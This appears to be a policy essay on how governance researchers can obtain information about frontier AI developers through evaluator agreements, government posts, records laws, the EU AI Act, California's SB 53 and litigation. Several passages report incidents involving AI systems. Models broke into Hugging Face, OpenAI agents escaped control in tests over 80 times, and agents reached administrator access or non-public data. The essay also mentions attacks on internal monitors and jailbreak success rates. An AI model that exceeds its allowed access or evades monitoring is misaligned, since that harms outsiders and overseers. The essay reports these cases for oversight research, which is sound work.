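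Redactions are hardest to judge when the confidential information is also the evidence of a danger. If a training method teaches a model to deceive its users, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. The company would have a legitimate reason to redact that passage and an obvious motive to hide the problem. Anthropic's terms are better on this point than those of OpenAI's summer pilot were, because METR can at least tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction. An arbitrator would help more, but these companies have not announced one. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them. A law requiring audits could take the decision about access away from the company.

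### What reaches everyone else

A governance researcher outside these agreements gets little beyond the published reports. METR's public lists show about ten publications from March to early November 2026 that relied on access granted by developers. They include reviews of risk reports, summaries of tests and the Hugging Face investigation. Researchers can use these to judge a company's safety claims, and the reviews on automated research also help forecasters.

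The reports are much less useful for other policy questions. The published terms of OpenAI's four agreements concentrate on alignment, monitoring and training, not on how people use its products or where its training data came from. Mowshowitz points out that none of the agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A legislature might want to know that more than any test result for a model, since many AI rules rely on companies following their own policies.

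Evaluators also speak to policymakers directly. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and wider risks from AI agents. Someone in his position can draw on what they have learned from confidential evidence, even when they can't disclose it. A policy researcher who wants that knowledge may find it more realistic to join an evaluator than to negotiate their own agreement with a developer, though they would have to accept the evaluator's confidentiality rules.

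Anthropic's first tier might suit policy researchers who want to stay at their current organisations. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and a policy organisation could similarly review a section on incident reporting or internal decision-making. But Anthropic has to approve what first-tier evaluators publish. Researchers who advise legislators on regulating Anthropic would find that hard to accept, and the legislators should too.

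Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers, rather than companies, pursue a structured access programme with an independent mediator. If the mediator chose the researchers, a developer could no longer favour projects that suited it. The mediator would still need material to offer researchers, and companies have so far offered policy-relevant records mainly to organisations they already trust.

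In the meantime, the most useful part of Apollo's reports for a policy researcher may be the list Apollo has promised of questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI leaves that list in, legislators will have a specific account of what a developer would not or could not show to people working inside its offices.

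## What does a researcher gain and lose by joining a government body?

A governance researcher who joins a government testing body or regulator may see material that developers show to very few people, but gives up much of their freedom to publish. A political decision can take away most of the freedom that remains. In June 2026, for example, Trump administration officials told the main US testing body to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

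### What staff can see

The UK's AI Security Institute gets its access through voluntary agreements, including its access to the non-public classifiers mentioned earlier. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave it details of their safeguards. Government testers can also use knowledge that outside evaluators lack. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, a tester may need facts that no university publishes to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work.

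In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Nobody could have done this work with only a subscription, because customers don't have access to those monitors.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It also relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* adds that developers often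 supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

One of CAISI's most detailed publications needed no confidential information from a developer. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in October 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation still depended on CAISI's position in government, because some benchmarks were private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

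The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal basis for its access. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and training compute, and to give it to the Office on request. An AI Office employee could therefore learn the training compute that outsiders work hard to estimate. The Office's powers to enforce these rules took effect only in August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have published any model evaluation that used such documents. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, argues that the Act does not cover models a company uses only internally, which would leave the Office unable to request documentation on them. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which advises governments.

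A researcher interested in compute thresholds would probably learn most at the AI Office, while someone studying safeguards would do better at one of the testing bodies. None of the three is an obvious place to learn how people use chatbots. A job at any of them also doesn't give access to everything the body holds, since such organisations usually restrict sensitive material to the people who need it.

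### Ways in

Researchers can apply for a staff post or arrange a secondment, in which they work for the government for a fixed period while staying employed by their home institution. In the United States, universities and some non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. Legislative fellowships, such as those run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, place people with scientific or technical training in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Researchers can also join expert panels while keeping their ordinary jobs.

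| Route | Confidential information from developers | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff post at a testing body or the AI Office | Yes, where the work requires it | Designing tests, writing guidance, advising ministers or commissioners |
| Secondment to the same body | Often the same as staff in similar posts, unless the home employer creates a conflict of interest | Similar, for a fixed period |
| Legislative fellowship | Rarely | Drafting bills, preparing hearings, advising a legislator |
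| EU scientific panel | Only for particular tasks | Warning the AI Office about risks, advising on which models need stricter rules |

A legislative fellow has little access to technical information about frontier AI because legislators have little themselves. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. A fellow working there that month could have helped write the questions, but would probably not have read the reports. A fellowship may still be the best route for someone who wants to shape a law, since they can notice that a bill defines "frontier model" badly without seeing a developer's confidential information.

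Serving on the EU's scientific panel falls between holding a government job and advising from outside. The panel advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk. Its members must be independent of AI developers and keep what they learn confidential. The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model, but members don't automatically have access to developers' documents.

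Some researchers influence governments without joining a government body. Charbel-Raphael describes a slow method in which he finds out what an official is working on that month, sends short notes on it, and introduces the official to useful people. Officials who come to trust him start asking for his advice. This gives him some idea of what people in government are thinking, but no right to any developer's information.

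### Secrecy, nationality and later jobs

Confidentiality rules continue to apply after a researcher leaves. EU officials must keep protecting information they received at work, and US law makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation. A former AI Office employee who published an estimate of a model's training compute would therefore face the problem described earlier, that a good estimate looks like a leak even when it is based on public sources. The consequences could be worse than for someone who had only signed an agreement with a company.

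Government employees often need approval to publish even when they reveal nothing secret. An EU official has to inform the Commission before publishing anything about the EU's work. The Commission then has 30 working days to object, and to do so it must show that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. Americans with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit related writing for review, and this obligation continues after they leave the government.

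Nationality rules exclude many researchers from government jobs. US security clearance normally requires American citizenship, and permanent posts at the European Commission generally require citizenship of an EU country. The British civil service is open to some foreigners, including Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, but security clearance usually requires several years of UK residence. A Brazilian researcher at an American university could advise a senator from outside government, but would not normally qualify for a job testing models in a classified environment.

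The rules on later employment are mainly a problem for people who want to join a company. A former US official can never represent a company before the government on a specific agreement or dispute they personally worked on. Someone who negotiated CAISI's testing agreement with Google, for example, could not later represent Google on that agreement, though this ban would not stop them from working on a general AI bill. British civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after leaving. EU officials must report new work for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid it if it relates to their recent duties and creates a conflict. A university post is less likely to cause problems under any of these rules.

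### A benchmark that outsiders can't discuss

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary early access to frontier models mentioned earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

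Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other trusted partners. The government has to accept confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements in return. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Anyone can criticise a law that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because the threshold is public. Researchers can estimate which models exceed it, propose a different figure or argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure. They can't do the same with a classified benchmark they have never seen. Suppose an NSA analyst realises that the benchmark leaves out an important type of attack, so that dangerous models score below the threshold. The analyst can tell colleagues with the right clearance, but can't publish a paper about the flaw or explain it at an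 open hearing. A university researcher who suspects the same flaw has no way to check.

The government has the same good reasons as other evaluators to keep its test questions secret, but withholding the threshold or the names of the models above it is harder to justify. The order does not specify whether the government should publish either.

The order allows agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't define which researchers qualify. Developers take part in the process and may learn whether their own models are covered. Independent researchers have nothing to bargain with, and under its terms the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

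The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, points out other gaps. The order doesn't say what counts as a covered frontier model, and a voluntary scheme could miss important models if their developers declined to take part. Companies that take part might face more probing questions about architecture, training data and their own test results. If so, government staff would learn much of what governance researchers want to know, but the rules would prevent them from passing it on. The briefing also warns that hackers may target agencies that hold sensitive details about many models.

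### What happened to CAISI in 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried the order out. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said staff were still testing models internally. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

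The order set a deadline of 1 August for the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing. Some of CAISI's work may have reached the public through the UK institute, whose list of publications includes a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, next to items from July.

CAISI also lost two directors within months. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started as director, which some officials linked to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White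 House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the closer relationship to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

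A researcher who joined CAISI in January 2026 hoping to publish evaluations would have lost that opportunity within six months, even if their contract had not changed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements between NIST and the developers did not provide for public transparency about testing, so the White House broke no promise to the public. Someone considering a similar job should find out whether a law protects the body's right to publish or the body publishes only because the current government allows it.

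### How does a policy job at a developer compare?

People who do policy research inside companies have run into publication limits too. Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and later advised executives and the board on preparing for far more capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he explained that he had trouble publishing on all the subjects he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much."

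Publication was only one of his reasons. He also wanted to be less biased, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from anyone with a financial stake in the industry. He expected to lose some information about the latest systems, but he believed public evidence was enough to show that policymakers should act urgently. Policymakers would also be less likely to dismiss the warning as hype if it came from outside a company.

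Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI until September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises reporting by WIRED, whose sources said he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he reportedly described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Brundage's own explanation.

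Cunningham did manage to publish some research that needed inside data. While at OpenAI, he co-authored work on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*. Few government employees could have done the same, because most governments don't have OpenAI's usage records. He now works at METR, where he studies AI capabilities and how to measure them.

A company employee usually gets a deeper view of one developer, while a government employee may see models from several. The company's private information may also lose its value quickly, if Shlegeris's estimate of about 2.5 months is right. Either employer can stop a researcher from publishing, but a company mostly threatens dismissal or a lawsuit, while a government can prosecute someone who discloses classified information. One clear advantage of working for a government is that the researcher's salary doesn't depend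 on the success of the company they are assessing.

### Should good researchers go inside?

Charbel-Raphael thinks people who work on AI safety put too much effort into research papers and too little into work that the public never sees. He guesses that 90% of policy work in government is largely invisible, and puts the figure for his own organisation at 70%, mostly private notes to individual policymakers. As one example, he says the AI Office first planned to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry alone, until somebody persuaded it to include civil society. Someone outside the discussions might not have learned of the plan until it was too late to object.

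Expertise in government bodies is also scarce enough that one person can make a difference. CAISI has $10 million a year to assess companies that spend billions. A competent researcher there might correct a mistake in a test that determines how the government treats a model, whereas their next paper would compete with thousands of others for attention.

Charbel-Raphael's examples show that private work matters, but they aren't strong evidence that researchers need government jobs. When a draft UNESCO report on limits for AI left out dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, CeSIA wrote the missing section as an outside adviser. He also acknowledges that CeSIA wasn't present for most of the decisions he lists, and that he often doesn't know who was responsible. A colleague told him that outside pressure may have made those decisions possible, and he partly agrees. He accepts that influence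 over the executive is fragile and can disappear after an election, and CAISI lost much of its public role even without an election.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for a network of research institutes outside government, at universities and non-profits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. They would test models and publish both methods and results. She argues that government testers concentrate on national security, so others have to examine subjects such as privacy and the reliability of information. She also doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. OpenAI has lobbied for more support for CAISI, which could mean that the company respects the testing or that it prefers a tester it gets on with.

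The events of 2026 support her point about accountability. The public learned from people who talked to reporters that CAISI had stopped publishing. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect staff who were still there. Current employees had good reason to keep quiet, so if every expert on model testing had worked for the government, few people would have been free to explain why the missing reports mattered.

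Companies probably draw more people away from independent research than governments do. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and most people capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that hires from a company gains expertise without taking anyone from independent research. Independent research loses more when a government hires the only person at a small think tank who understands compute thresholds, especially if the new job prevents that person from writing about them.

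For most governance researchers, a fixed term in government seems better than a permanent move, if the body can still publish. They would have to leave the confidential figures behind, but they could keep a general understanding of how officials make decisions and what records a developer is likely to have. Brundage seems to have used his experience this way after leaving OpenAI. His six years there must have helped with the list of internal records in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he co-wrote.

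## Which laws can outsiders use to obtain the information?

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union gives governance researchers a general right to see a developer's technical records. Researchers can ask governments for records that officials already hold, and in the EU some can get data from the largest online services. Regulators, courts and auditors have stronger powers to obtain information, but they usually have to keep what they learn confidential.

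| Law or procedure | Who may demand the information | Who may read it | What a governance researcher can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK freedom-of-information laws | Anyone | Anyone, after release | Government records, minus most company secrets and security material |
| EU access-to-documents rules | EU citizens and residents | Anyone, after release | Commission documents, with similar exceptions |
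| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers, through a regulator | Those researchers | Data about risks from very large platforms and search engines |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Officials and experts bound to secrecy | A summary of each model's training data |
| California's SB 53 | The state | The public for safety documents, officials for incident reports | Safety frameworks, test summaries, yearly incident totals |
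| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state | The public for safety documents, officials for incident reports | Safety frameworks, a yearly state report |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | The auditor | A summary of each audit |
| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Their lawyers and experts | Whatever reaches the public court file |
| Official investigations | The investigating body | Its staff | Complaints, hearings and reports |
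| Share offerings | The securities regulator | Anyone | Finances and major business risks |
| California's AI whistleblower rules | Nobody, since staff volunteer it | State and federal authorities | A yearly anonymised report |

### Asking a government for its records

Freedom-of-information laws cover records held by public bodies, so a researcher can use them to request records from the government bodies that test OpenAI's models, but not from OpenAI itself.

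Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency. A researcher who wants the results of CAISI's tests on an unreleased model, for example, can write to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and describe the records. NIST has 20 working days to decide, though federal agencies often take much longer. If the records contain a company's confidential information, NIST normally has to notify the company, which can object and sue to stop the release.

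The company would probably rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 US Supreme Court ruling in a case brought by a South Dakota newspaper, companies no longer have to show that release would seriously harm their competitive position. They only have to show that they keep the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Another exemption protects classified records, which would include the cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026. A third protects advice and drafts that officials wrote before making a decision.

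The commercial exemption applies only to information the government obtained from somebody else. If CAISI staff ran a test and calculated the score themselves, the developer arguably never supplied that score. NIST could reply that the score still reveals confidential information about the model. A court might have to settle the point, but the argument makes CAISI's own results better to request than the documents a developer sent in.

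The Act also does not cover White House offices whose only job is to advise the president. If CAISI's work and senior officials move to such an office, outsiders might be unable to request new records under the Act.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Officials can refuse to release what a company told them in confidence. They can also withhold information that would damage a company's commercial interests or national security, but they must first weigh the public interest in releasing it. Anything supplied by the intelligence agencies, which work with the institute on cybersecurity, is exempt without that weighing. Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying or hiring a lawyer.

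EU citizens and residents can request documents from the European Commission, including the AI Office. The Commission must refuse if release would harm public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. For some kinds of file, such as merger files, EU courts let the Commission presume harm without examining each document. If the courts treated AI Act files the same way, a request for a developer's documentation would almost certainly fail.

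#### What requests have produced

The best-known successful requests about AI concern subjects other than model tests. In 2023, Time magazine used EU rules to get documents about OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act, including a paper in which the company argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. In 2025, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had in his official role.

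A case in Oregon shows how broadly a company can claim secrecy. The Oregonian newspaper asked the city of The Dalles how much water Google's data centres there used. The city called the figure a trade secret, and when the local district attorney ordered its release, the city sued to block the release. It gave up after 13 months. The records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

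A researcher would probably do best to ask for facts about the government's own conduct, such as the text of a testing agreement, the number of models an agency has evaluated, or the date it told a developer about a problem. These would reveal little about how anyone builds a model. Agencies must usually release the harmless parts of a document even when they withhold the rest, and a researcher studying incident reporting could learn a lot from the dates alone.

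### Data from the largest online services

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer than any other law to giving researchers a right to a company's internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one where the service is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must examine "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or minors. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the order on the grounds that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a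 serious security weakness, but it must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides whether to accept the change.

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since October 2025. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of what they can request, including the results of pre-launch tests of new features. Researchers must publish their findings, so unlike auditors, they can use what they learn in policy work.

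Article 40 covers AI chatbots that are part of a designated service, such as xAI's Grok on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Google Search is also a designated service, so a researcher could plausibly ask for data on the AI-written summaries at the top of its results.

Article 40 is harder to use for stand-alone chatbots. Researchers can't use it for ChatGPT until the Commission designates the service, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to do so. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature during the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. A designation might cover only that feature.

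Even then, Article 40 would mostly help with usage data and product tests. A request for a model's training compute would probably fail, because the applicant would have to explain why they needed the figure to study a systemic risk from the service.

Researchers at non-profits without a university link may not qualify as members of a "research organisation". Harrington and Vermeulen warned that this definition could exclude policy groups. But Article 40 also requires designated services to let researchers, including those at non-profits, study data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

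Researchers can also get usage data from users. EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and volunteers can pass on their chat history to researchers. The sample won't represent all users, because people who have embarrassing or sensitive conversations are less likely to donate them.

### What the EU AI Act keeps inside the Commission

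Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

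Article 78 limits who can read the results. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. A policy researcher would therefore see a model's documentation only if appointed as an expert, and could not publish it.

Developers must publish a summary of the data used to train each model, using a form written by the AI Office. For data collected from the web, they list the most heavily used 10% of internet domains. Researchers could learn much more about training-data sources from these summaries than from what most developers have volunteered.

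The form is much less useful for calculating compute. Developers report the amount of training text by choosing one of three bands: under a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a 10,000-fold range. DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 would both fall in the top band, as would a model trained on ten times as much text. Developers also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

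The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. For 22 models, Epoch AI could not determine whether the stricter EU rules apply. The list could settle this without revealing exactly how much compute any developer used.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office detailed safety reports. They have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The code's provision on access for outside evaluators doesn't cover policy researchers.

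### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some documents public but lets only officials read certain reports. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025).

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk tests, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this summary in a system card. The law doesn't require them to publish training compute, training data or usage figures.

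The redaction rules are better than those in some voluntary agreements. A developer can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. In OpenAI's summer pilot, by contrast, the evaluators could not reveal that anything had been redacted.

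Outsiders have already used these documents to accuse a company of breaking the law. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework meant. The group could make this argument only because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But it couldn't sue, because only California's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties.

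#### Reports that only officials read

California's SB 53 exempts two kinds of report from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to obtain them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also keeps these internal-use reports from anyone in the office who does not specifically need them.

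The law requires a public report only for "deploying" a model, which means making it available to outsiders for something other than development or evaluation. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases. Most of what Charnock and colleagues wanted developers to disclose about internal deployment would, at best, go into a file that researchers can't request.

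From 1 January 2027, the office has to produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. These totals could easily mislead people because the definition of an incident is so narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
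- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it under the last item. If the state's first report gives a very low number, a legislator could wrongly conclude that models rarely escape from tests.

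In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the public about their models' break-ins within a week of identifying them. SB 53 would have given them 15 days to tell even officials, so its deadline would not have brought out the news any sooner.

Even officials may rely on voluntary disclosure. After OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the intrusion, the AI science adviser to the Office of Emergency Services said he wanted a "third-party deep dive" into how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

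### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. New York's public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so researchers probably won't be able to read the incident reports. The annual report could still be valuable if it describes individual incidents instead of only counting them.

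Illinois goes further with SB 315, which MINT Research reports Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission a yearly independent audit of their compliance and publish a high-level summary. A compliance audit could check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which none of the company's four agreements covers.

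How much readers can trust a summary will depend on who picks the auditor. A developer that commissions its own audit can choose a firm known for being easy to work with, which will want to be hired again. Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select". His organisation, AVERI, endorsed the Illinois bill and hopes to see much more auditing, so it has an interest in the outcome, though it refuses cash from frontier developers.

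In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed "independent verification organizations". Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that these bodies would check whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. They compare this with aircraft safety, drug approval and financial auditing, where the company does not make the final judgement on its own results. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this approach. The bill had not passed when they wrote in August, and it doesn't seem to have become law since.

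Freedman and Hadfield expect licensed verification to build expertise outside the companies and to give insurers a basis for pricing AI risk. Policy researchers would gain potential colleagues who understand the technology and don't work for a developer, but they would gain evidence only if the verifiers had to publish their reasons as well as a verdict. A federal law could also reduce the information available to them, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Researchers therefore have reason to check whether any national bill preserves the public documents that California already requires.

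### What comes out in court

People who sue a company can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. A researcher who isn't a party to the lawsuit can't demand evidence, but can read what enters the public court file.

Copyright cases have revealed facts about training data that the companies had not published. Court filings unsealed in January 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, to train its models. In June 2025, a judge wrote in a ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Neither company earned points in the transparency index for disclosing anything this specific.

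Lawsuits produce much more evidence than the public sees. In the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Policy researchers lack this kind of usage data, but only the other side's lawyers and experts can study it, under a court order that restricts its use. A researcher hired as an expert witness could see the conversations but couldn't publish from them.

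#### Proving that you need the evidence

Judges don't grant every request for evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how companies resist handing over evidence about AI and other automated systems. Some argue that the other side hasn't shown it needs the evidence, and others argue that trade secrecy, user privacy or cost justifies withholding it anyway. Together these arguments create what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22", because people often need the evidence to show why they need it.

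Cen and colleagues' clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Criminal defendants have asked to examine its source code for errors. The researchers found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

One California court held that published articles and patents described the method well enough. A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, partly because of what had happened with another DNA program, FST. Outsiders could examine FST's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. They found that the program ignored some of the less informative parts of a sample, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have spotted this omission from the documentation. The New Jersey court also noted that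 TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven studies cited in its favour.

Readers of a system card are in a similar position, because the card describes a method and reports the developer's own tests but may omit the detail that contains the mistake.

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that one side in an AI case often has and the other lacks: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Most debate about access concerns the first four. The other three matter because a plaintiff who wins access to a model still needs people who understand it and machines to run it on. A policy non-profit that received a developer's complete training logs would also need expertise and machines to use them.

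They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A party that can't examine a model's internals may learn as much from user logs and enough computing power to run large tests. For policy researchers, this suggests asking for the least sensitive information that would answer their question. Someone who only needs to know whether a model exceeds a compute threshold could ask how many days the chips ran instead of requesting the training logs.

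The cases behind this research mostly concern older or narrower systems. Criminal defendants also have far less money than a plaintiff like the New York Times, and a rich plaintiff will often do better. But few plaintiffs sue over the questions that governance researchers care about, and a company may settle before anything becomes public when the evidence starts to look bad for it.

### California against OpenAI

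State officials have stronger powers than private plaintiffs because they can demand evidence before they sue. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

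California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on them.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint made public a figure that OpenAI had given Bonta's staff: in its tests, the company had lost control of AI agents on more than 80 occasions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

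The figure of 80 counts OpenAI's own reports, which IBTimes UK notes are not all confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to a break-in at another company. Nobody has published the number of test sessions involved, so outsiders can't turn the figure into a rate, as they could with Anthropic's. The figure does show that the Hugging Face intrusion was far from the only case, which nobody could have known from that incident alone.

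Even a state with a subpoena may not get all the information it asks for. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions and that such attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The office said this about seven weeks after the subpoena. The state also says in its complaint that the true extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

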